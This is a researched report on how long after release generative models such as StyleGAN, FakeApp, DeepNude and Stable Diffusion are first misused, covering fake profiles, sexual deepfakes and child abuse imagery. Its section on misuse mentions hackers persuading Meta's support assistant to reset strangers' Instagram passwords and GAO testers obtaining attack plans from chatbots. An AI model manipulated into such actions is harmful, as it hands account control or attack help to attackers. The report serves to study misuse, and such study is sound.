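# How long after release do misuses of generative models first appear

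## What counts as a release, a misuse and a first appearance?

On 23 January 2023 ElevenLabs, a London start-up, announced a public test of software that imitates a person's voice from a short recording. Six days later, according to Vice, users of the web forum 4chan posted clips, apparently made with that software, of celebrities' cloned voices reading out racist and violent material.

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, sound, video or code on request. How quickly people begin to misuse them matters most to a developer still deciding how to release its next model. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can watch what customers do with it, limit how fast they use it, cut them off or repair the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that a developer who has let everyone download the model gets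 no such feedback. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision.

If misuse usually appears within a few weeks, a developer could offer a model as a service for a few months, see what people do with it, and then publish it with some idea of the harm to expect. Those months would be much less informative if misuse usually takes two years to appear. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, warned against reading too much into an absence of misuse. A capability that nobody has misused yet may be of no use to criminals, or they may only need a convenient app to start using it.

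### Weights, source code and hosted services

Most current generative models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose varying strengths are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training consists of passing examples through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a file of numbers, often very large, that is for practical purposes the model.

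Source code consists of the instructions people wrote to train or run the network. Someone who has the weights can start using the model the same day, given a big enough machine, but someone who has only the training code must first find the data and pay for the computing to train it.

A hosted service runs a model on the developer's computers, so users don't need a machine that can run it and can't access its weights. They type requests into a web page or send them from another program through an application programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Tse and colleagues warn that malicious users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

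Whether a model is offered as a hosted service or for download affects the evidence of misuse as well as the risk. The operator of a hosted service may keep a log that links each output to an account, but no one keeps such a log for a model that people run on their own computers. The first misuse of a downloaded model may therefore go undetected until a victim, a police force or a journalist finds it.

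### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. Public debate tends to divide models only into open and closed.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Solaiman's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly, though the developer may announce the model or build it into a product | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
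| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as time passes | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into the developer's own interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Connect other software to the model, and sometimes fine-tune it through the service | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter a copy, without all the materials behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also examine the training data, code and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

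Staged release is a timetable, whereas the other entries in this list are kinds of access. For example, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text model, in four sizes over nine months of 2019. Solaiman also treats gating, or admitting only approved users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. Gating does not reliably keep others out, because approved users can share their passwords or pass on the weights.

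From here on, release means the moment when people outside the developer gain access to a model, whether through a hosted service, an invited test, a leak or a download. One model can have several releases. Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. OpenAI moved DALL·E 2, another image generator, from hosted access to an API after seven months. The six-day figure for ElevenLabs also depends on which start date is used, because the company's launch notice mentions earlier testers who were already using the platform daily.

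A research paper does not count as a release, even if it causes alarm. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video in real time. Three years after it appeared, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. A detailed paper can help other people rebuild a method, but the copy counts as released only when outsiders can use it.

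People may also be allowed to use a model but unable to run it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability from access in this sense. Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large text model, but running even a reduced-precision version on their own premises took at least eight specialised processors at roughly $25,000 each. Few school bullies or small-time fraudsters would spend the total of about $200,000. Simple apps make models easier to use. When someone puts a friendly interface on an image generator, people with no technical skill start making sexual images of others. Such an app does not change the model's release date, but an account of any misuse that came through it should mention the app.

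### What counts as misuse

Misuse here means a person's deliberate use of a model to deceive, abuse, defraud or attack others. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 191 cases from the media, uses a similar definition but also includes attacks on AI systems themselves. The definition used here excludes several things that the news often calls misuse.

A proof of concept is a demonstration by researchers or journalists that a misuse is possible. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (US Government Accountability Office, October 2026), for example, describes how the agency's staff obtained attack plans from four widely used chatbots with no intention of carrying them out. Testers look for weaknesses, sometimes as soon as a model is out, so counting their findings would make misuse appear to start sooner than it does. The distortion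 can be considerable. Marchal and colleagues tallied the tactics in their cases by purpose, and 37 of 249 were for research. Among attacks on AI systems themselves, they found only two real ones. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms, has a stricter policy. In its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors normally to leave out security demonstrations that led to no harm or near harm.

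Discussing a possible misuse does not count as misuse either. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a path from awareness, when people with bad intentions learn of a capability and think it could help them, to deployment, when they succeed in using it, and then to sustained use, which depends on whether the results are worth the effort. A forum thread about how well a cloned voice might fool a bank is evidence of awareness, and misuse starts when someone calls the bank with that voice. The 4chan clips of January 2023 were also forum posts, but they count as misuse because the posts themselves contained the abuse.

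Accidents lack the intent that misuse requires. A lawyer who files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up has caused harm, possibly serious, but did not set out to deceive the court. Marchal and colleagues exclude malfunctions of this kind where no identifiable person is behind the harm, and Atherton and McGregor class the false citations as a failure, which they keep separate from misuse.

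A person's intention is harder to determine when they use an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses agents' autonomy under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. Whether an event counts as misuse depends on what the person told the agent to do. Ordering an agent to break into a company's network is misuse, however many of the steps the agent takes alone. A break-in does not belong in a record of misuse if the agent did it while carrying out a harmless errand. An outside investigator who sees only the break-in may be unable to tell which happened.

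Tricking a model is a borderline case of misuse. A user who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules and does nothing further has not attacked anyone. In April 2026, though, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies that incident under security vulnerabilities and attacks. It is also misuse, because the hackers used the assistant to take over those accounts.

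### Measuring the lag

Three dates matter in any case: the release (*r*), the earliest misuse now known (*m*) and the first public report of that misuse (*p*). They give three intervals:

- time to first misuse = *m* − *r*
- reporting delay = *p* − *m*
- time to first report = *p* − *r*, which is the sum of the other two

A hypothetical image generator shows how much depends on the choice of *r*. Its developer publishes a paper in March 2024, invites a few testers in April and opens a public service in May. The weights leak twelve days later, and the developer releases an official download in June. On 8 June a man uses the leaked weights to make a sexual image of a former partner. A newspaper reports it on 16 September, so the reporting delay is 100 days for any choice of *r*.

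| Clock starts from | Date in 2024 | Time to first misuse | Time to first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper (not a release) | 1 March | 99 days | 199 days |
| Invited test | 2 April | 67 days | 167 days |
| Public hosted service | 14 May | 25 days | 125 days |
| Leak of the weights | 26 May | 13 days | 113 days |
| Official download | 20 June | −12 days | 88 days |

A critic of open models could say that misuse took 13 days and the developer could reply that it came before the official download, and both would be right. Going by newspaper reports, the lag was about four months from the public launch. The leak is the right starting point for a question about open weights, because the man used the leaked copy. The invited test is a better starting point for measuring how long the model went without any misuse.

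Later evidence can shift these figures in opposite directions. Suppose court papers made public on 24 February 2025 reveal an earlier case, a fraud through the hosted service on 20 May 2024. Counting from the service's opening, the time to first misuse drops from 25 days to 6. But the public learned of this misuse 280 days after it happened, so the time to first report rises from 125 days to 286.

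Delays on this scale are common. Allmendinger and colleagues merged three public databases into a list of 9,001 AI incidents and looked for the date on which each harm began. They found one for only 4,276, fewer than half. For incidents with both dates, the database date was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and the middle half of the gaps ranged from 5 to 485 days. These figures are only a rough guide to the reporting delay for misuse. The list includes malfunctions as well as misuse, and a database's date is not always that of the first report. Also, when the researchers knew only the month or year a harm began, they used the first day of that period, which lengthens the gap.

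Part of the difficulty is how the databases assign dates. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to enter the date of the harmful event if they can establish it, or else the first harm in a continuing episode or the earliest event in a series. Failing those, editors use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report, and finally the publication date of the main source. Two neighbouring entries can therefore hold different kinds of date, though the rule is a sensible way to fill a single field. The OECD's monitor finds incidents in daily news. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it adds articles to an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. A court document that gives an earlier date but surfaces months later could easily not be attached to the entry it should correct.

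Some misuses have no clear first day. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, single out influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to shift opinion, often using false personas. These campaigns run for months and change over time, and journalists often describe them as a whole without dating individual posts. The earliest dated post then has to serve as the start of the campaign's use of a model, although the actual start may be earlier.

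In arguments about open models, "lag" also refers to the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) puts this at four to seven months and warns against confusing it with the time an attacker needs to find a substitute for a withheld model, or with the date of any actual attack.

Each case history below gives the earliest known misuse, the first public report of it, and the release event from which time is measured. If only the report has a date, the time from release to the report is an upper limit on the time to first misuse. If nobody has documented a misuse, the time from release to the end of observation is a lower limit, and statisticians call the case censored.

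## How soon were face generators and face-swapping tools misused?

The earliest well-dated cases involve faces. Between late 2017 and the end of 2019, people used neural networks to put actresses' faces into pornographic videos, to make clothed women in photographs appear naked, and to give fake social media accounts the faces of people who do not exist. The lag before misuse ranges from a few days to more than two years, depending mostly on which starting date is used.

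### How the software makes a face

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator sees both real and generated pictures and estimates how likely each one is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights so that it makes fewer mistakes and the generator's weights so that the discriminator makes more. After training, the generator no longer needs the discriminator, and each new list of random numbers produces a new face.

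Early face-swapping programs used an autoencoder, a network with an encoder that compresses a picture into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that code. To swap the faces of two real people, a programmer trains one shared encoder *E* with two decoders, *D*₁ for pictures of the first person and *D*₂ for pictures of the second. Since both sets of pictures pass through the same encoder, the code comes to represent what they have in common, such as expression and the angle of the head. The programmer then encodes a video frame *x* of the first person and rebuilds it with *D*₂. The result, *D*₂(*E*(*x*)), is the second person's face with the first person's expression.

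Anyone with a trained GAN can produce faces immediately, but someone swapping faces in 2018 first had to collect hundreds of pictures of the victim and train a model specifically for the two people being swapped.

### Katie Jones

In December 2018, Tero Karras, Samuli Laine and Timo Aila of the chip maker Nvidia described a GAN called StyleGAN in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). Nvidia released the model publicly two months later. Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *StyleGAN* dates Nvidia's creation of the code repository to 4 February 2019, and Synced's *NVIDIA Open-Sources Hyper-Realistic Face Generator StyleGAN* (2019) reported the release on 9 February. The release included trained weights, so users didn't have to train the model themselves, which Nvidia estimated would take five weeks on one high-end processor or one week on eight.

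Running StyleGAN still took a powerful graphics card and some programming. Within days, Philip Wang, a software engineer at Uber, removed those obstacles with ThisPersonDoesNotExist, a website that shows a new face each time a visitor reloads the page. It was online by 13 February, when The Next Web published *Thispersondoesnotexist.com is face-generating AI at its creepiest* (2019). Synced reported that Wang wanted to "raise some public awareness for this technology".

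In March, someone using the name Katie Jones began sending LinkedIn invitations to people in Washington's foreign policy circles. The profile listed a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank that employed nobody of that name. Fifty-two people accepted, including a deputy assistant secretary of state and a senior aide to a senator, according to *Experts* (Satter, 2019), the Associated Press article that exposed the profile. Paul Winfree, an economist whom the White House was considering for the Federal Reserve board, also accepted. He told Satter that he accepts every request he gets.

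Keir Giles, a Russia specialist at Chatham House in London, was more careful because he had recently been caught up in a separate espionage operation. He also thought he would have heard of a real colleague in his field. *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns* (Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, 2019) gives most of the remaining dates. The counts in the table start on 4 February for the code and weights and 13 February for the website.

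| Event in 2019 | Date | Days after code and weights | Days after website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest date consistent with "early March", when contacts began | 1 March | 25 | 16 |
| First contact with an exact date (Winfree) | 28 March | 52 | 43 |
| CSIS replies to a query about the profile | 2 April | 57 | 48 |
| Associated Press article | 13 June | 129 | 120 |

The time to first misuse was therefore about a month, and at most 52 days. The reporting delay was longer, between 77 and 104 days. The Jones profile was at least eleven weeks old by the day before the article came out. Giles and his co-authors recall that on that day, a speaker at a conference in Riga introduced GAN-made images as a future threat and asked whether someone could use fake faces for nefarious purposes.

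The experts judged the face by eye. Mario Klingemann, an artist who had looked through tens of thousands of generated portraits, told Satter he was convinced it was fake. Hao Li, who ran a graphics laboratory at the University of Southern California, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek. Munira Mustaffa, one of Giles's co-authors, counted more than 15 such marks. A reverse image search found no other copies of the picture online, whereas a photograph stolen from another website would probably have turned up.

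That is good evidence that a GAN made the picture, but weaker evidence that the GAN was StyleGAN. The security company Sophos quoted Chris Schmidt, a software engineer who had built his own website with StyleGAN, as being certain that the picture came from StyleGAN "or a closely related network". Nvidia had published a predecessor, Progressive GAN, in 2017, and if the face came from that model, the lag was more than a year. The timing favours StyleGAN, since the profile became active just after a free website began offering generated faces. But it is circular to use the timing to identify the tool and then use the tool to work out the timing. Later accounts tend to omit this doubt. The *Methodology* page of Which Face Is Real?, an online quiz about fake faces, states without qualification that faces created by StyleGAN "are being used in espionage".

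Nobody has established who made the Katie Jones profile or why. Intelligence officials have long complained of spies on LinkedIn, and experts told Satter that the profile's behaviour was typical of them. Yet none of the more than 40 contacts he interviewed admitted receiving a message from it. Giles and colleagues suggest possible purposes including sending malicious software to people who trusted the profile, mapping who knows whom, a trial run and a joke. They also mention Robin Sage, a fake persona that security researchers used in 2010 to see who would befriend her. If Katie Jones was a similar experiment, the profile was a proof of concept rather than a misuse. Deception for espionage seems likelier, but StyleGAN's one-month lag depends on that guess and on whether StyleGAN generated the face.

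### From one profile to a network

The first known bulk use of generated faces came about nine months after Katie Jones, in a network of Facebook accounts promoting The BL, a pro-Trump media outlet. The network existed before it used such faces, so the change can be dated fairly closely. Snopes' *How a Pro-Trump Network Is Building a Fake Empire on Facebook* (2019), published on 12 November, listed more than 300 fake profiles. Their operators had mostly taken over old foreign accounts or used stock photographs and pictures of celebrities such as Helen Mirren and Glenn Close. Most of those profiles later disappeared from Facebook. Snopes' *If Facebook Is Dealing with Deceptive ‘BL’ Network, It’s Not Working* (2019), published on 13 December, reported more than 400 new profiles with artificially generated faces.

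So the switch probably happened between 281 and 312 days after StyleGAN's release, and the reporting delay was a month at most. StyleGAN had been available throughout, but the operators seem to have turned to it, or something like it, when their recognisable photographs had become a liability. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 324* dates the incident to 12 November, the day of an article that describes no generated faces.

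On 20 December 2019, Facebook removed 610 accounts, 89 pages, 156 groups and 72 Instagram accounts. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Georgia, Vietnam and the US*, linked them to Epoch Media Group, a US media company, and to people in Vietnam working for it. He said only that "some" accounts had AI-generated photographs. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab, 2019) and the analysis firm Graphika had examined part of the network and found dozens of such accounts. The two groups knew of no earlier large-scale use of AI-generated photographs on fake accounts. Wired's *Facebook Removes Accounts With AI-Generated Profile Photos* (2019) mentions 18 images that the researchers thought a GAN had probably made. Specialists at a university in Naples checked one of them and were 99.9 percent certain that a GAN had made it. Snopes counted 400 new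 fake profiles, but nobody verified the origin of every face.

Generated faces then became common. In September 2020 Facebook took down a small network with links to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind influence operations around the 2016 US election, and Graphika's *IRA Again Unlucky Thirteen* describes the network's use of generated faces. OPB's *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (2022) reports that more than two-thirds of the influence operations Facebook's parent company had removed that year used them. Salespeople had started using them too. *This salesperson does not exist* documents 1,003 LinkedIn accounts with GAN faces, many of which apparently existed to find customers for real companies.

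Accounts with generated faces were still a small share of all Twitter accounts. Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, collected almost 15 million Twitter profile pictures in March 2023 and found 7,723 generated ones, or 0.052 percent. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, examined a random sample of about 254,000 active users that June. They estimated that 0.021 to 0.044 percent used generated faces, or around 10,000 accounts active each day, and they treat this as a lower bound. Many of the 1,353 fake accounts they studied closely spread scams and spam or repeated other people's posts in a coordinated way.

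Both teams searched only for GAN faces. GANs put the eyes in almost exactly the same place in every picture, so Yang and colleagues looked for profile pictures with that eye placement and checked the candidates by hand. Ricker and colleagues trained a neural network to tell faces from ThisPersonDoesNotExist apart from real photographs. These methods may miss faces from other generators, and DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) shows that text-to-image models such as Midjourney can draw the symmetrical glasses that GANs get wrong. The counts are therefore a poor measure of how common fake faces are now, and we can't tell from them whether anyone used one before Katie Jones.

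### Face-swapped videos and DeepNude

Face-swapping had reached the public more than a year earlier. In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Samantha Cole reported on him for Motherboard, Vice's technology site, on 11 December. He told her he had used pictures from the web and freely available software, including Keras and TensorFlow, two general-purpose toolkits for building neural networks that had been public since 2015.

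The user put together the program and misused it himself, apparently before anyone else had a copy. The time from release to first misuse was therefore negative.

In January 2018 another Reddit user published FakeApp, a desktop program that let people run the method without writing code. Users still had to gather the pictures and leave a computer training for hours. On 24 January Cole reported that people were already making pornographic videos with it, so the first misuse came no more than 23 days after release. Giles and colleagues note that Twitter, Pornhub and several other platforms soon banned such videos.

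Misuse came even sooner with DeepNude, a program that went on sale on 23 June 2019 and whose only function was to turn a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Cole wrote about it on 26 June. The next day its anonymous maker withdrew it, saying that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high". He had told Cole that it used pix2pix, code that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had published in November 2016. Pix2pix learns from pairs of examples to convert one kind of image into another, such as a sketch into a photograph. The maker said he had trained his version on more than 10,000 nude photographs.

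The first report of DeepNude's existence came three days after its release, but it did not include a dated misuse. Cole's trials of the program were a proof of concept, and her article did not identify a victim. However, so many people visited the website that it went down, and an ordinary customer misuses such a program the first time they use it on a photograph of a woman who has not agreed.

### Research code and easy applications

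| Misuse | Research code or toolkit | Lag from the code | Easy application | Lag from the application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swapped pornography | TensorFlow, November 2015 | About 24 months | FakeApp, January 2018 | At most 23 days |
| Fake nudes | pix2pix, November 2016 | About 31 months | DeepNude, 23 June 2019 | 3 days, to the first report |
| Invented profile pictures | StyleGAN with weights, 4 February 2019 | 25 to 52 days | ThisPersonDoesNotExist, by 13 February 2019 | 16 to 43 days |

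Fake nudes and face-swapped pornography appeared years after the research code, but within days or weeks of an easy-to-use application. The Berkeley researchers could have watched for this kind of misuse for two years after publishing pix2pix and wrongly concluded that there was little to worry about. The misuse began when one person with a motive did the training and built an interface.

The short lags are less surprising given that FakeApp and DeepNude were both made for misuse. FakeApp came out of a forum devoted to fake pornography, and DeepNude had no other use. Their lags show how fast people take up a tool built for abuse, but are weaker evidence of how soon people misuse a general-purpose product with an easy-to-use interface. Counting from TensorFlow's release also lengthens the measured lag, because TensorFlow contains no face-swapping model and someone first had to invent the method.

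StyleGAN was also research code, but there was no such wait. Nvidia had already trained the model, so Wang needed only days to put it on a website. Whoever made Katie Jones may have used that website or run the weights directly. The two became available so close together that we can't tell from the dates which was used.

People used these tools to make pornography almost immediately, but by September 2019 they had not used them to make the political forgeries many expected. Giles and colleagues offer some reasons. Opponents can compare a faked speech with the original and discredit whoever spread it, and crude editing often works just as well, as in a video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, appear drunk. Fake pornography did not have to convince anyone, because viewers on the Reddit forum knew the videos were fake and watched them anyway.

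## How soon were open image and video generators misused?

FakeApp and DeepNude were each made for one kind of abuse. In 2022, two developers released general-purpose models that generate images from written descriptions. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats that year as a turning point because making a photorealistic picture no longer took much skill, time or specially collected data. OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in April but kept the model on its own servers. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August and let anyone download the weights.

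Both are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise at each step. To draw a new picture, the software starts from noise and repeatedly subtracts the network's estimate, while the user's text guides the result. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, which saves enough computing to produce a picture in a few seconds on a home graphics card.

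### Stable Diffusion in August 2022

Stability AI meant to release Stable Diffusion in stages. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, the company announced on 10 August that about 1,000 researchers would get the model, then released it to everyone on 22 August. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, written for the research stage, directed approved researchers to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, for the weights. More than 10,000 people were already testing the model through the chat service Discord and making 1.7 million images a day.

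The plan failed because someone leaked the weights, and 4chan users used them to make nude and pornographic pictures of celebrities. The AI Incident Database entry *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, five days before the public release.

That date is uncertain because the entry rests on a single article from TechCrunch, a technology news site, and the database's dates are not always those of the first harm. It is also hard to reconcile with the 12 days that Solaiman gives between the first hosted release and the leak. Counting from 10 August puts the leak on 22 August, when Stability AI published the weights anyway. A leak on 17 August would mean the hosted test began on 5 August, which is plausible because the test was already large by the 10th. ActuIA gives no day for the leak but also places it before the public release.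 So the weights leaked between 10 and 21 August, and by the 17th if the database's date is correct.

News of the misuse spread quickly. The OECD entry *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation*, dated 24 August 2022, mentions fake celebrity nudes and says Reddit had banned several forums for distributing such content.

| Clock starts from | Date in August 2022 | Days to misuse on 17 August | Days to OECD entry on 24 August |
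|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted test | By the 10th | At least 7 | At least 14 |
| Weights offered to researchers | 10th | 7 | 14 |
| Leak | 10th to 17th | 0 to 7 | 7 to 14 |
| Public release | 22nd | −5 | 2 |

The negative figure depends on the database's date of 17 August. ActuIA and the database both place the leak before 22 August, but neither explicitly dates the pictures that early, though people who had the leaked weights had little reason to wait. Even without the database's date, the OECD entry puts the misuse within two weeks of the research release and two days of the public one.

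Stability AI had already trained the model, as Nvidia had with StyleGAN, and users built easy interfaces almost immediately. By 29 August, there was a browser-based control panel, a Photoshop plug-in and instructions for running the model on a Mac (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The people on 4chan had used the model without these tools.

Stability AI's safeguards were weak after it released the weights. The package included a classifier that blocked sexual images by default, but users could switch it off. The licence banned illegal uses, but Kamachee and colleagues call such terms effectively unenforceable for a model that people run at home. They found no public sign that the company had tested how easily people could make intimate images of real individuals.

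### From celebrities to private people

The first victims were mostly famous people. Stable Diffusion's training data included pictures of them labeled with their names, so a prompt containing a name could produce a likeness. No prompt would reliably produce the face of someone who wasn't well known, such as a classmate or a former partner.

DreamBooth removed that limit in September 2022, about a month after the public release. It fine-tunes an image model on three to five pictures of one subject to link that subject to an unusual word. When a later prompt includes the word, the model draws the subject in the scene described. The subject can be a pet, a piece of furniture, or a person whose photographs someone has copied from social media.

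A second technique, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, made the results easy to share. It keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose one layer's weights form a grid *W* of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers. LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* is 1,000 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 1,000. Training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so the correction fits in a small file that anyone with the base model can add to it.

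People shared LoRA files in large numbers. Civitai, a site for exchanging image models, reported that its users trained 446,000 of them in 2024. Most are harmless. But *Deepfakes on Demand*, Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of research on models posted on Hugging Face and Civitai, reports that 96 percent of the models made to imitate real people targeted women. The people who posted them openly advertised many for sexual use, despite the sites' rules.

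Easy-to-use applications came next. Dozens of "nudifier" websites let customers upload a photograph and receive a fake nude without knowing anything about models. Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023, thirteen months after Stable Diffusion's release. ActiveFence, a company that monitors online abuse, estimated that the number of discussion threads about making such images of private individuals rose by 400 percent between 2022 and 2023.

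These figures show when the abuse spread, but not when a private individual was first victimized. Kamachee and colleagues say only that dedicated communities had formed "within months" of the release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that pornography made with offshoots of Stable Diffusion spread quickly, and that some of it resembled real people. The AI news site The Decoder reported on Denis Shiryaev, the head of an AI company, who used Stable Diffusion to show how a clothed photograph could be turned into a nude and warned of another DeepNude scandal. His demonstration was a proof of concept, so it doesn't establish when the first private individual was victimized.

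By 2026, most targets in at least one large community were private people. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected posts made between 27 January and 8 March on a 4chan board where users ask others to make sexual fakes. Automated detectors found 24,105 fake images and videos in the posts. A program built on Google's Gemini classified 55.8 percent of the people in them as non-celebrities. In a test, the program correctly classified 88 of 100 images that the researchers had labelled by hand.

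Cui and colleagues contrast their figure with 4.7 percent in earlier research. Much of that gap probably comes from the choice of site, because the older marketplace they compare with, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrity targets and the 4chan board has no such rule. Requests are better evidence of whom people want to target. Of 16,876 requests on the board, 12,615 were about people who were not celebrities. There is no matching count from 2022, though, so we can't tell from these requests how fast the change came.

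Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, and its successors were still in heavy use on the board. Cui and colleagues attribute about 42 percent of the fully generated images to them. Removing the shared add-ons had not worked well. Of the sexual models that users had moved to an archive site, 63 percent had at some point disappeared from their original host but could still be downloaded. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

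### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual images of children online and has them removed, documented offenders' use of image generators in a 2023 report. The report came out between 4 and 16 months after Stable Diffusion's public release. The misuse may have started much earlier, because offenders hide this material, whereas the makers of the celebrity fakes posted them on an open forum. Common Sense Media's *Stable Diffusion*, a review by a US child-safety group, links the model to sexual images of children that people sold online.

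Part of the problem was the training data, which included pictures Stability AI had taken from LAION-5B, a list of billions of captioned images on the web. In December 2023, sixteen months after the model's release, Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found sexual abuse images of children in LAION's data, and LAION took its datasets down. Common Sense Media notes that a July 2023 update was supposed to block some of the worst outputs, but users could remove the protection or keep the older version.

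In the United States, companies and members of the public report suspected child exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. They cover generated imagery and other exploitation involving generative AI, such as guides to grooming children and the use of nudifier apps. The number of reports can also rise because companies look harder for abuse or begin to label reports as AI-related. Those changes alone are hard to square with a fourteenfold increase in one year, but it is unknown how much of the increase is due to more abuse.

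The IWF reported a 26,362 percent rise in photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, or about 265 videos found in 2025 for every one in 2024. A ratio that large suggests its analysts found very few in 2024, so it is better evidence of when the videos became common than of how common they are. Video generators that anyone could download and run at home became much better over the same period.

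### DALL·E 2 and the filtered Stable Diffusion

DALL·E 2 was available four months before Stable Diffusion, and Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of it to make intimate images of particular people. OpenAI had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data. It also blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the finished images, required users to register and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these controls, another proof of concept.

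DALL·E 2 is therefore a censored case, but only the first four months after its release in April 2022 are informative. From August, anyone who wanted such pictures could get a free model with a filter they could turn off, so they had little reason to try to get around OpenAI's. Kamachee and colleagues also discuss only misuse at scale, and a few isolated attempts might be visible only to OpenAI.

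DALL·E 2 differed from Stable Diffusion in its training data as well as in its closed weights, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. Stability AI's next model, Stable Diffusion 2.0, helps a little because it was also released for download, but the company had filtered adult content out of its training data. According to an April article in Fortune (2023), the company made changes in November 2022 to stop explicit images after reports of celebrity nudes, but users could still get round them because the company publishes its code.

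Few people seem to have made explicit pictures with the second generation of Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues used three explicit terms to search for pictures on Civitai and got at least 179,345 results for the first generation, 128 for the second, and at least 300,000 for SDXL, a July 2023 model whose technical report did not mention filtering sexual content. The counts of fine-tuned versions follow the same pattern.

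| Base model | Fine-tuned versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions per ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (August 2022) | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (November 2022) | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The ratios suggest that the filter had a more modest effect than the near-perfect one the first column implies. They imply about 76,000 ordinary versions of the first generation and only 930 of the second. People avoided version 2 for nearly everything, and the sexual share of what they did make fell from about a third to a sixth. The filter may have caused some of this general neglect. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned the model because it could not generate sexual content. Changes in the model's design or in fashion may also have contributed. Still, this is evidence that the contents of an open model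 affect how much people misuse it, and that the short lag of August 2022 did not result only from publishing the weights.

### Open video models

Kamachee and colleagues wrote their paper because they saw the same thing happening with video. They listed the ten families of open video generators from 2024 or later that had more than 10,000 monthly downloads on Hugging Face on 8 October 2025. They then searched more than 50 websites, forums and chat groups for a way to count how often people used each family for sexual and for ordinary material, but most had no usable numbers. That left six Reddit forums (three sexual and three not), Civitai, and a website that archives models Civitai might remove.

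Wan 2.x, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, came first on two of the three measures.

| What the researchers counted | Wan 2.x share of ordinary results | Wan 2.x share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Search results for each model on Reddit | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% |

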